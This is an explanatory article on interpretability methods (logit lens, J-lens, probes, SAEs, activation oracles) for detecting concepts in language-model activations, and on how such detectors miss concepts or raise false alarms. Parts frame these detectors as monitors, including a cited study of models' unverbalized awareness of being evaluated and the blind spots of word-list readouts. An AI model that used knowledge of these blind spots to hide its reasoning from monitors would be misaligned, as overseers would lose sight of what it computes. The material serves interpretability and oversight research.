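# Detecting concepts in neural network activations beyond exact keyword matching

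## How activations are turned into words and searched for a concept

A concept detector uses a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input, to decide whether it is representing a particular concept, such as spiders, danger, or the possibility that someone is testing it. Researchers build these detectors because the text a language model writes leaves out much of what the model computes while producing it. A common design translates the activations into words and then searches those words for the concept's name.

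### From a prompt to an activation

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". To produce that answer, the model has to identify the animal as a spider, but the word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. A good detector for *spider* should fire somewhere between the two.

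The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Short common words are usually one token each, while "photosynthesis" takes several. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, typically several thousand numbers long. At the start, this vector encodes little more than which token is there. Each layer reads from the vector and adds to it. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one position.

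After the last layer, the output layer rescales the finished vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score. At the final word of our prompt, "is", the token "8" has the highest score.

The model already has machinery for turning a vector into words, but applies it only to the final vector. A detector that looks for *spider* at an intermediate layer needs three parts. A readout turns the activation into something a person or a program can inspect, such as a ranked list of tokens or a sentence. A matching rule specifies which contents of the readout count as the concept. A threshold sets how strong the match must be before the detector fires. For the spider prompt, one complete detector would rank the whole vocabulary at the word "is", two thirds of the way up the network, and fire if the token "spider"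 is among the top ten.

The readout, the matching rule and the threshold can fail separately. If the readout produces a list of noise, no matching rule can recover the concept from it. If the list contains "web" and "arachnid" but the rule accepts only "spider", the rule misses a concept that the readout captured. A negative result therefore shows only that one combination of readout, rule and threshold found nothing in the places searched.

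### The logit lens and the J-lens

The simplest readout applies the output layer early. This is the logit lens:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, norm is the model's own final rescaling step, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Sorting the tokens by these numbers gives a ranked list. The formula gives the output the model would produce if every remaining layer left the activation unchanged.

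The remaining layers still do a lot of computation. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the logit lens works only if a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction that the concept will have at the output. A network doesn't have to do this, because each layer can use whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last few have to align with $W_U$. Readouts from early layers therefore tend to look like gibberish.

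The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is an attempt to correct for this. It dates only from July 2026, when Gurnee and colleagues published it, so all the evidence about it is months old. The idea is to nudge an activation slightly and work out how the nudge changes the final layer, both at the same position and at every later one. For small nudges the relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. With $d$ numbers in the activation, the Jacobian has $d \times d$ entries, each giving the change in one number at the final layer per unit of change in one number at layer $\ell$. The lens uses the average of many such matrices:

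$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\; t,\; s \ge t} \; \frac{\partial h_L^{(s)}(x)}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}(x)}$$

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The mean is over texts $x$, positions $t$ where the nudge happens, and positions $s$ at or after $t$. The last layer is $L$. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

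Averaging is meant to keep the model's general disposition to produce the word for a concept and remove the particular use the current context makes of that concept, a distinction drawn by Gurnee and colleagues. In our prompt, a nudge towards *spider* makes the model more likely to output "8", because the prompt is about legs. In a text about poisons, the same nudge would make other words more likely. Across a thousand unrelated texts, the common effect of these nudges should be to make the word "spider" itself a little more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

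Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what survives this washing. For a direction $v$ of unit length in activation space, the strength with which the averaged matrix passes it on is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = a(v) \, \rho_\tau(v) \, \rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect's direction is across later tokens, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. If a direction has large effects that point a different way in every text, $\rho_c$ is near zero and the lens almost entirely removes that direction. The words in the list therefore reflect something stable about the model, but a detector that relies on them can miss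 a concept that is affecting the model in a way specific to one prompt.

The lens also gives each token a vocabulary direction, the direction in activation space that most raises that token's score. For token $n$, this is row $n$ of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. To check for a single word, one can skip the ranking and compute how far the activation points along that word's direction.

Fitting a J-lens takes one forward pass and $d$ backward passes per text (batched in practice). This is done once per model, and each reading then takes a single matrix multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand texts of 128 tokens, though their lens already beat the alternatives when fitted on ten. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the released code differs slightly from the formula. It sums over the later positions instead of averaging over them, and it skips the first 16 positions of each text, where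 activations are atypical. If all texts have the same length, and the formula means a plain average over pairs of positions, the sum and the average differ by a constant factor. The norm step cancels that factor, so the rankings stay the same. The raw scores still change, so a threshold tuned on one implementation's raw scores may not work on another's.

The J++-lens is a recent refinement that Petrowitsch and colleagues credit to Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and weights the clusters by how well their readouts recover the known hidden step in a set of practice questions. The result is still one matrix per layer, so people read it the same way.

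### How the J-lens compares with the logit lens

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares both lenses on a prompt similar to ours, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in Google's small open model Gemma-3-4b. The logit lens shows unrelated words like "been" and "not" in the lower half of the network, and "spider" appears only after layer 26 of 34. With the J-lens, "Spiders" enters the list at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

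Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on six sets of prompts with a known hidden step. It recovered more of the steps than the logit lens on all six. The margin was modest on two-hop facts and word associations, and substantial on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos. They also tested whether the model uses the concepts that the lens finds. When they swapped the *spider* component of the activation for *ant*, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6", and across 50 two-hop questions such swaps redirected Sonnet 4.5's answer 70% of the time. However, the J-lens was the worst lens they tried at predicting the model's next token. This fits its purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes lenses that estimate the next token from the J-lens, which characterises how an activation influences outputs more generally.

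Results from outside Anthropic are mostly favourable to the J-lens. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, for a commentary invited by Anthropic, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He rated the lens as clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. An independent reimplementation, *JLence*, reproduced five of six headline findings on Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters. The advantage over the logit lens can be small. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), which tested the Italian model Minerva-7B, the J-lens found a suppressed answer in 25 prompts and the logit lens in 21, at the depths where both did best.

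The replication failed on GPT-2. When scored by how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Refitting on more text did not help. The models' small size and the choice of score may both be part of the reason. The J-lens also did worse on next-token agreement in tests by the lab that developed it. *JLence* tested a single 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the better lens depended on the score. On next-token agreement, the logit lens was level or ahead in the middle layers. But on a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between second and fourth by layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranked it in the hundreds or thousands until about layer 22. However, the GPT-2 test also scored tokens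 up to five positions ahead, which should favor the J-lens, and it still did worse. Before trusting either lens on a new model, it makes sense to run both on a few prompts with known hidden steps.

### Readouts that are not lists of tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and a feature need not correspond to any single word. To label a feature, researchers usually show a language model the passages that activate the feature most and ask for a short description. The readout is then a list of active features with their labels, so searching it for "spider" means searching another model's summaries, which can be unreliable. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that such descriptions tend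 to be too broad and change with the prompt and the model that writes them. In the best-known early attempt, which described single neurons rather than SAE features, only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions predicted the neuron's behaviour well enough to score 0.8 out of 1.

A probe outputs a score instead of words. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, that a researcher trains on activations with labels such as "spider" and "not spider". Whoever labels the examples decides in advance what counts as the concept, and afterwards the researcher only has to compare the probe's score with a threshold. Probes take little compute, but each one detects only the concept it was trained on. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a probe can also pick up information that is present in the activation but that the model never uses.

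An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It takes an activation and a question, such as "Which animal is the model thinking about?", and generates a written reply, so it isn't limited to concepts that a single token can express. However, detection then depends on how the question is phrased, and a fluent reply may be based more on the oracle's guesswork than on the activation.

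A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question. One model writes the description, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The description can express relations that a bag of words cannot, such as who is deceiving whom. But because the two models are trained together, the first model can start writing statements that have no basis in the activation but that the second has learned to use to rebuild it. Gurnee and colleagues say the method is more expressive but risks this kind of confabulation and takes much more compute.

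### What counts as a match

Exact-term matching declares a concept present only if its name appears in the readout. Write $n$ for the name and $h$ for the activation. The rule comes in four usual versions:

- The name has rank 1, meaning that no other token scores higher. Gurnee and colleagues used this when they told a model to think of something while copying an unrelated sentence.
- The name is in the top $k$, with $k$ often 5 or 10.
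- The name's own score exceeds a cut-off: $\langle v_n, h \rangle > c$, where $v_n$ is the vocabulary direction of $n$ and the brackets denote the inner product. Some detectors use the cosine instead, which ignores the lengths of the two vectors.
- The name is a substring of a description, whether the text comes from an SAE label, an oracle or an autoencoder.

The versions can disagree about the same activation. A token's rank depends on how other tokens score. If "spiders", "Spider" and "arachnid" all score highly, they can push "spider" out of the top three even though the concept is strongly active, while the score rule would still detect it. Some token also has to rank first even when the readout is pure noise, so the rank rule can report a concept that isn't there. Substring search can produce false matches too. A search for "ant" matches "important" and "elephant", and a search for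 "spider" matches a description that ends "with no mention of spiders".

How strictly strings are compared and how many places are searched matter as much as the version of the method, though neither is usually part of a method's name. On Gemma, the top token was "Spiders", which a letter-for-letter comparison with "spider" rejects. In their tests of hidden steps, Gurnee and colleagues counted a step as found if it reached the top $k$ at any layer. With 25 layers and $k = 10$, the step's name can appear in 250 places at a single position. Scanning a passage of 100 tokens this way raises the number to 25,000, so a detector that searches everywhere needs a stricter threshold than one that searches a single place.

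A wider search accepts words other than the concept's name, which can come from a semantic field or a semantic neighbourhood. A semantic field is a group of words that divide up one area of meaning. For citrus fruit, it would include orange, lemon, fruit and peel; for *spider*, perhaps web, silk, venom and arachnid. The field depends on the language, so someone can list its words from a thesaurus without examining the model. A semantic neighbourhood is the set of words or directions closest to the concept under a stated measure of similarity, for instance the 20 tokens whose vocabulary directions at layer 22 have the highest cosine similarity with that of "spider". It changes with the model, layer and measure. The two sets overlap only partly. A neighbourhood can contain spelling variants and translations that a thesaurus doesn't list, as well as opposites and competing concepts. For example,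 "hot" is often near "cold", and "ant" may well be near "spider". A neighbourhood could also omit words that belong to the field, such as "venom" for *spider*.

### How to score a detector

Suppose we have 1,000 activations and know, from a source other than the detector, that the concept is present in 100 of them. If the detector fires on one of those 100, that is a hit, and if it doesn't, that is a miss. If it fires on one of the other 900, that is a false alarm. Precision is the share of firings that are hits, and recall is the share of activations containing the concept that the detector fires on. The counts below are invented.

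| Detector (invented counts) | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the top 10 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 890 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Any of 30 related words in the top 10 | 70 | 30 | 90 | 810 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The wider detector finds 30 more cases but raises 80 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how rare the concept is. If the concept occurred once in a thousand activations instead of once in ten, with both detectors unchanged, precision would fall to about 3.5% for the name alone and 0.7% for the longer list. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how precise a monitor will be when most of the text it checks is innocent.

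AUC, short for area under the curve, does not require a fixed threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a median AUC of 0.717 across four benchmarks for a list of words read through the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues report a different area when they compare lenses, one that summarises how often a known hidden step appears in the top $k$ as $k$ grows and involves no negative cases.

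AUC does not depend on how rare the concept is, so it can rank detectors in the opposite order from precision. If each detector in the table gives only a yes or a no, matching the name alone has an AUC of 0.69 and matching the longer list has an AUC of 0.80. But if the concept is present in one case in a thousand, about 993 of every 1,000 alarms from the longer list would be false.

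## Why the concept's name is often missing from the readout

The name-only detector in the invented table missed 60 of the 100 activations that contained its concept. A longer word list would fix only some such misses, because their causes differ. Sometimes the readout is full of related words, and sometimes the model is using the concept in a form that no word in the list expresses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, provides most of the clear cases because they chose prompts where they knew in advance what Claude Sonnet 4.5 should be representing.

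### Members of a category instead of its name

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens at "ook", a token from the middle of "crookedly", where the visible text has nothing to do with fruit. Over a range of layers the top token was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes came near the top. At intermediate layers the leading tokens were "fruit" and words for the mental act, such as "imagine", "thoughts" and "focused". In the last few layers the list switched to "edly", the next token to copy.

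A detector that required "citrus" to rank first would have failed wherever one of these words led. Yet anyone reading the list could guess the instruction. (Most people told to think about citrus fruits would probably picture an orange too.)

The same thing happened when the model read lists of words. After the single word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal words dominated it, including animals the model had not yet read. With 80-word lists from one category, nearly the whole category was in the top 25 within the first few items, whereas with lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were there at any one time. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through the directions of its members. A detector for "animal" can therefore miss a list of animals, and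 a detector for one particular animal can fire on a list that doesn't include it.

You can recognize this cause by a theme among the top tokens that changes when the content changes. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals together, words from both categories alternated in the ranking at "ook". A search for the concept's name can also miss simpler cases, such as spelling variants and translations. For example, in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found the Chinese token for Italy active alongside the English one in Qwen 3.6 27B. A search for English strings would miss the Chinese token.

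### A value spread over its neighbours

In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. The second line had 40 characters. At the line break after it, the readout contained "lines", "sentence" and "length" at earlier layers, and "forty" at later layers, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty".

The right word is in the list here, but other tokens score almost as high, so a rule that accepts only the top token can easily miss it. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the leading number token matched the true width. On the larger Claude Opus 4.5, it matched 14% to 56% of the time, depending on how they worded the instruction.

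The evidence doesn't settle whether the model's running count is only approximate or whether the count is exact and the lens blurs it. When the researchers asked directly for a line's length, the model answered correctly on nearly every trial, so a precise value reaches the output. But when they intervened on the count by shifting every value in the forties up by twenty at once, an answer of "46" became "65" instead of "66", so the representation seems to be spread over nearby numbers.

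A detector that reads a single early layer may also find only an approximation of the concept. When the researchers analyzed the intermediate value 21 in the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they also found "twent", 26 and 29. They note that a near miss can appear while a concept is still forming, and the exact one a few layers later. Some values have no exact token. Neel Nanda points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that many models split numbers into single digits, so a model could well have a direction for twenty-two but no token to match it.

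The sign of this cause is a cluster of competing tokens that lie close together on a scale, with the true value moving up and down the ranking from layer to layer.

### A property in use without its label

A fluent model will supply an adjective where the grammar needs one, and it can do so without the word "adjective" coming up anywhere in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with a paired-question design:

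1. They take a short passage with some property, such as a tense or a dialect.
2. They put one of two questions in front of it. One asks the model to predict the next word, which it can get right only by respecting the property. The other asks it to name the property.
3. They apply the J-lens at every token of the passage and count the positions where the property's label is in the top ten.

The passage is identical in both versions, so any difference in the count must come from the question.

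When asked for the next word in a passage that called for an adjective, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared at any position. When asked to name the part of speech, it answered "adjective", and adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions. For a passage about past events, "past" appeared when the model was asked when the events took place, but never when it only had to continue the text. Four more passages, on dialect, register, tone and grammatical number, showed the same pattern. The model's continuations fit the property every time (it wrote "colour" after British spelling, for example), so it had the information under both kinds of question.

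These six examples use one passage each, so they don't show how often labels go missing. A line-wrapping experiment with eleven passages provides stronger evidence. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the line at roughly the right column. That requires some count of characters, yet number tokens were almost entirely absent from the readout. When the researchers asked for the line's length instead, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the passage where the answer was "46". The intervention that changed this answer to "65" did not move the line break. So the model evidently doesn't rely on the directions of the number words to decide when to wrap.

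To measure the tense case, the researchers built a probe from the difference between average activations on past-tense sentences and on others, then removed the part that 25 J-lens directions could best express. A past-tense sentence raised the probe's score by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. When the researchers told the model to *imagine* a property that the text lacked, the label's score typically rose by several standard deviations across four properties, including tense, while the probe's score hardly changed. A search for "past" can therefore miss a sentence in the past tense and match one in the present tense.

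The concept's name isn't always missing. For Spanish passages, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about as often when the model was just continuing the text as when it had to name the language. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which computations will pass through directions that can be read out as words.

An investigator can recognise this cause by checking whether the model's behaviour depends on the property while the top tokens are about something else, and then whether the label appears once the prompt asks for it. Because the question changes what the model computes as it reads, a label that appears in the second check proves only that the lens can express the property, not that the label was there before. A monitor that reran ordinary text with a question in front would therefore measure a different activation.

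### How much of a concept fits into words

A concept's direction in the activations and the direction of its name are different vectors. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much they have in common. They recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. This gives a vector $c$ for the concept that owes nothing to any lens. They then approximated it with a few vocabulary directions:

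$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{16} a_i v_i + r, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

The $v_i$ are the 16 vocabulary directions that together fit $c$ best, the $a_i$ are their weights, and $r$ is the remainder. A search procedure called gradient pursuit finds the directions approximately. Their weighted sum is the word-readable part of $c$. Across concepts and middle layers, it accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. If we treat variance as squared length, the cosine between the whole vector and its word-readable part is about 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees.

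To see what each part does, the researchers told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Before it answered, they swapped the chosen item for another from the same category. They used only one part at a time and scaled every change to the same size. They counted a swap as successful if the new item appeared among the model's top five outputs.

| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | New item in the top five |
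|---|---|---|
| The J-lens direction of the name | not applicable | 88% |
| The word-readable part | 6–7% | 59% |
| The remainder | about 93% | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the word directions. The remainder's effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant directions at their original values, which prevented later layers from writing the new concept back into them.

The middle column gives shares of variance, which describe the length of a component. A figure of 93% therefore doesn't mean that a word-based detector misses 93% of cases. A name enters the top ten if its score beats those of other tokens, which can happen even when the component is short, as the spider prompt shows. If the purpose of a detector is to catch what the model could report if asked, the small word-readable part is the right place to look.

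The table also doesn't show that the remainder carries no information. The outcome in this test was a spoken word, which favours directions that the J-lens defines by their effect on words. The test also scaled the directions to equal strength, whereas in normal operation the remainder is much larger. The tense probe shows that the remainder can carry information, because it still responded strongly to past-tense sentences after the researchers removed its word-readable part. A detector that learns from labelled examples can therefore use information that a list of words leaves out.

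The split between the word-readable part and the remainder depends partly on how many words are allowed. In a second experiment, on 90 two-hop questions, the researchers built a vector for each hidden step from other prompts that implied it, and allowed 25 directions instead of 16. The word-readable share was then roughly 10–15%. Swapping that part changed the model's answer on 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it on 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they again held the word directions fixed. The remainder therefore had more effect here than in the naming task, mostly because later layers turned it into words. This is a good reason to check several later layers when a concept is missing from an early one.

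Most detectors don't need much of the information that a word-based readout misses. Gurnee and colleagues sorted SAE features by how sharply each one pointed at a few tokens. Leaving aside features that merely trigger the next word, at most about 15% of a layer's dictionary pointed sharply enough to count. Many of the rest track bookkeeping, such as the variable in a countdown loop or the first digit of a page range. But some could represent ideas that have no one-token name. In Qwen, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens, Nanda and two collaborators found tokens meaning "what does it mean" at ambiguous sentences, for instance at the line break that first suggests a text is a poem. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suspects that models with English vocabularies represent the same thing and that single-token directions can't capture it.

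In practice, when the concept's name is missing, the lens produces a list that makes no sense, even at a layer where it otherwise works. Gurnee and colleagues also found such lists, and don't know whether they reflect noise, concepts that have no name, or content that the reader fails to recognise.

### An order for diagnosing a miss

A positive control uses the same lens and layer as the real case to read a prompt where the model must be representing a known word. If that word doesn't show up, a miss on the real case is uninformative. On Sonnet 4.5, readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the network, and from about 92% of the depth onwards they turned into predictions of the next token. These boundaries will differ in other models.

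Wang and Reid found an extreme case in Ouro-2.6B, a model that passes its input through the same 48 layers four times. A standard lens, which targets the final output, returned punctuation throughout the first three passes. They then built a separate lens for the end of each pass. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, these lenses returned "Italy" from the second pass onwards, so the concept was already present in passes where the standard lens had returned punctuation.

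The concept's name may also be missing because the model can't do the task. Wang and Reid put a version of the riddle to Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, and it wrongly answered with the euro. "Italy" and related words were almost absent at every depth, and the empty readout was probably correct.

A control should resemble the case being tested. Recovering "spider" is weak evidence that the lens can express "adjective", and the naming question is a better control for that. Position also matters. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think about both citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both appeared at the token "ook", but words for neither appeared at "on", slightly later in the same sentence. Wang and Reid accept a readout if the known word ranks far better than chance and if changing the activation along the word's direction changes the model's output. With a vocabulary of 150,000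 tokens, chance is a rank of about 75,000, so a control word at rank 300 would be a clear signal, though any top-ten rule would miss it.

It helps to read the top tokens by eye, at several neighbouring layers and positions, before changing the matching rule. In Nanda's replication, a word-association test scored poorly, but the dataset allowed only one correct answer per item. On inspection, relevant words ranked much higher than others, and Nanda counted the test as a success. When Gurnee and colleagues gave J-lens readouts to an automated auditor, they told it to "look for the family, not one exact term", and to trust an idea more if it recurred across layers or nearby tokens.

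People find themes in noise, though, so it helps to mix in lists from a matched prompt without the concept and to read all the lists without knowing which prompt each came from. If words related to the concept appear in both sets, they aren't evidence of the concept.

The next step is to decide whether the match is too narrow or the concept is absent from the readout. If the lists contain category members, neighbouring values or other related words, and the matched prompt's lists don't, the match is too narrow and a wider one should help. If the control works and the lists are about something else, the concept is absent from the readout, though the model may still represent it. Wang and Reid's argument that the J-lens cannot distinguish a concept the model doesn't represent from one it represents but doesn't use for the next token seems too strong. The lens is an average over other texts,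 so a direction that usually affects the output should stay readable even when it doesn't affect the next token. Citrus fruits, for example, were readable although they had no bearing on the sentence Sonnet 4.5 was copying. But a direction with weak or inconsistent effects on the output can stay hidden at every layer.

The next check is whether the model's behaviour depends on the concept. If it does, as with the line breaks, the concept is present in a form that the list can't show, and more words won't help. Otherwise, absence becomes the more likely explanation. A second kind of readout is useful here, but it can also miss concepts that are present. In the Minerva-7B tests in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a linear probe detected the true answer behind only 14 of 29 errors, while the J-lens found it behind 25 in the same band of layers. The probe reached 18 at its best layer,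 much earlier in the network.

Gurnee and colleagues' automated auditor treated a concept's absence from the readout as proof that the model had not represented it. One question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 had represented a user writing in English as Russian before the user mentioned vodka. The auditor saw no Russian-specific tokens in readouts from a single layer and answered no. A natural language autoencoder had indicated otherwise. That method can confabulate, so it may have been wrong, but the auditor's evidence showed only that the J-lens produced no Russian-specific tokens at that layer.

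## Writing a list of terms for the concept

If a readout contains "orange" and "lemon" but the detector accepts only "citrus", the simplest remedy is to accept more words. Someone lists in advance the tokens that count as signs of the concept, and the detector fires if enough of them score highly. This needs no training and almost no compute, and anyone can read and challenge the list. The hard parts are choosing the words and combining their scores.

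### From the name to its other forms

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, built such lists for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a picture of the Canadian flag and asked which country it represents. At the last position before the answer, they applied a version of the J-lens fitted on questions about images. Their lists grow in four levels:

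1. The name token, which is the concept's name with a space in front. Tokenizers usually attach the space before a word to the word itself, so " Canada" and "Canada" are different tokens with separate scores.
2. The name in other capitalisations and spacings.
3. Inflections, aliases and translations, as long as each is a single token.
4. First pieces of forms that the tokenizer splits. It has no single token for " CANADA", so the list takes " CAN".

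| Level | Tokens it adds, with their ranks | List members in the top ten so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | " Canada" 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "Canada" 2, " canada" 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 加拿大 3, " Canadian" 7, "Canadian" 8, " canadian" 37 | 6 |
| 4 | "CAN" 42, " CAN" 70, "can" 578 | 6 |

Adding the second and third levels raises the number of these tokens on the list from one to six. The Chinese name for Canada ranks third, ahead of every form of "Canadian". Huang and Wang also tested 46 flags and 100 questions about ordinary photographs, and the share of the top ten tokens that were on the list rose substantially as the lists widened.

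The flag is an easy case, though, because the question asked for the country and the model was about to name it. " Canada" ranked first, so exact matching would have worked. With the wider list, the detector found five more signs of a concept it had already detected. Huang and Wang also expect concepts to spread over more tokens when they come from an image, because the prompt contains no word for them. The gain from adding word forms may therefore be smaller for text.

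There is better evidence that the extra forms matter. Huang and Wang started with 50 flags but dropped four from the count because those countries have no single-token name, so a strict search for the name token can't find them. They also replaced the *Canada* part of the activation with the *Australia* part, using only the directions of the listed tokens. For the question about the country, using the name token alone changed nearly every answer across their flag pairs. For the question about its capital, wider lists worked better than the name, although even the widest changed fewer than half of the answers. So the other word forms carry some, but not all, of the information that the model uses and the name alone lacks.

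### First pieces that match the wrong words

In the Canada example, the fourth level added nothing to the top ten and brought in weak evidence, since "can" is also a verb and a container. The problem is worse for *bicycle*. When the word has no space in front, the tokenizer splits it into "b" and "icycle", so the fourth level includes "b", along with " B" from " BICYCLE". A detector with " B" on its list would react to any word whose first token is " B".

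*Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) ran into this problem on a large scale. It trains language models in a way that gives credit for any word with the right meaning, using a fixed vocabulary of 9,061 concepts, each a list of words with similar meanings. The first token of each of the 49,387 listed words stands for the whole word. In Llama's tokenizer, "care" therefore stands for eight listed words: care, careen, careened, careening, careens, carefree, carelessness and careworn. The token belongs to 45 concepts, 12 of them only through longer words. A detector for *exhaustion* that listed "careworn" this way would also react to "care" in a text about nursing.

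*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) takes the stricter approach. Its readout, also called iLens, runs an activation through the model's remaining layers while blocking its access to every other position. For each target word, the paper tries six forms (lower case, title case and capitals, each with and without a leading space) and keeps only those that are exactly one token, because a shared first piece such as "Re" would match many unrelated words. Synonyms and inflections, such as "fridge" for "refrigerator" or "five" for 5, are filtered the same way and added to the same pool.

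The strict rule would discard about half or more of a typical list, depending on the model. Only 14,836 of Zheng and Shani's listed words, about 30%, are single tokens for Llama. For Falcon3, whose tokenizer keeps more words whole, the figure is 23,992, or 49%. The same list of words can therefore be used with different models, but the list of tokens has to be rebuilt for each tokenizer.

It is probably best to judge each piece separately. The first piece "safeg", which Zheng and Shani's vocabulary includes for Llama, can hardly begin anything but "safeguard" and its inflections, while "care" can begin many words. Before adding a piece, one can easily check which other words start with it by running a dictionary through the tokenizer.

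### Three ways to score a list

With more than one word on the list, the detector has to turn many scores into one. Let $T$ be the list, $r(t)$ the rank of token $t$ in the readout and $p(t)$ its probability. The three usual scores are:

$$\text{best rank} = \min_{t \in T} r(t)$$

$$\text{summed probability} = \sum_{t \in T} p(t)$$

$$\text{count} = \text{number of } t \in T \text{ with } r(t) \le 10$$

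Best rank is the closest to exact matching, because one good word is enough. Huang and Wang used it on photographs of 32 kinds of object. If " Bicycle" ranked third and " Bike" seventh, the score was 3. They accepted only complete words here, which makes sense, because a single stray piece could otherwise decide the score. (Some models, including Gemma, cap their output scores, which can produce ties at the top. Banayeeanzade and colleagues avoid these by ranking the scores before the cap.)

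Summed probability depends on how strongly each word appears, so one dominant token can outweigh the rest of the list. The count gives equal weight to every listed word that appears, so it is higher when more of them do. Suppose that in one readout the name ranks first with a probability of 0.6 and no other listed word is in the top ten. In another, five listed words rank between third and ninth with a probability of 0.02 each. The first readout scores higher on best rank and summed probability, while the second scores higher on the count, by five to one.

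The method used to score a list can change which readout does better. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared iLens with the J-lens on five text tasks in Qwen3.5-27B, averaging over layers. A listed token was in the top ten 29.4% of the time with iLens and 20.9% with the J-lens. But the summed probability of the listed tokens was higher with the J-lens, at 5.4% against 4.3%.

The count can't exceed the number of tokens on the list, so a concept with three tokens can never score above 3, however strongly the model represents it. This makes the count a poor way to compare different concepts, although it is fine for comparing the same concept across inputs. It also treats spelling variants as separate evidence. The six Canadian tokens in the top ten come from only three words: Canada, Canadian and the Chinese name. Counting each word once, whichever of its forms appears, avoids this double counting.

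Adding a word to the list can strengthen each of these measures of evidence but never weaken it. A longer list therefore looks better on cases where the concept is present, even if the added words are useless, but it also produces more false alarms. If every readout were a random ordering of a 150,000-token vocabulary, a list of $m$ tokens would have an average best rank of about $150{,}000/(m+1)$ and an expected count of $10m/150{,}000$.

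| Tokens on the list | Average best rank by chance | Expected count in one readout | Expected total over 100 positions and 25 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 0.00007 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 16,700 | 0.0005 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2,900 | 0.003 | 8.3 |

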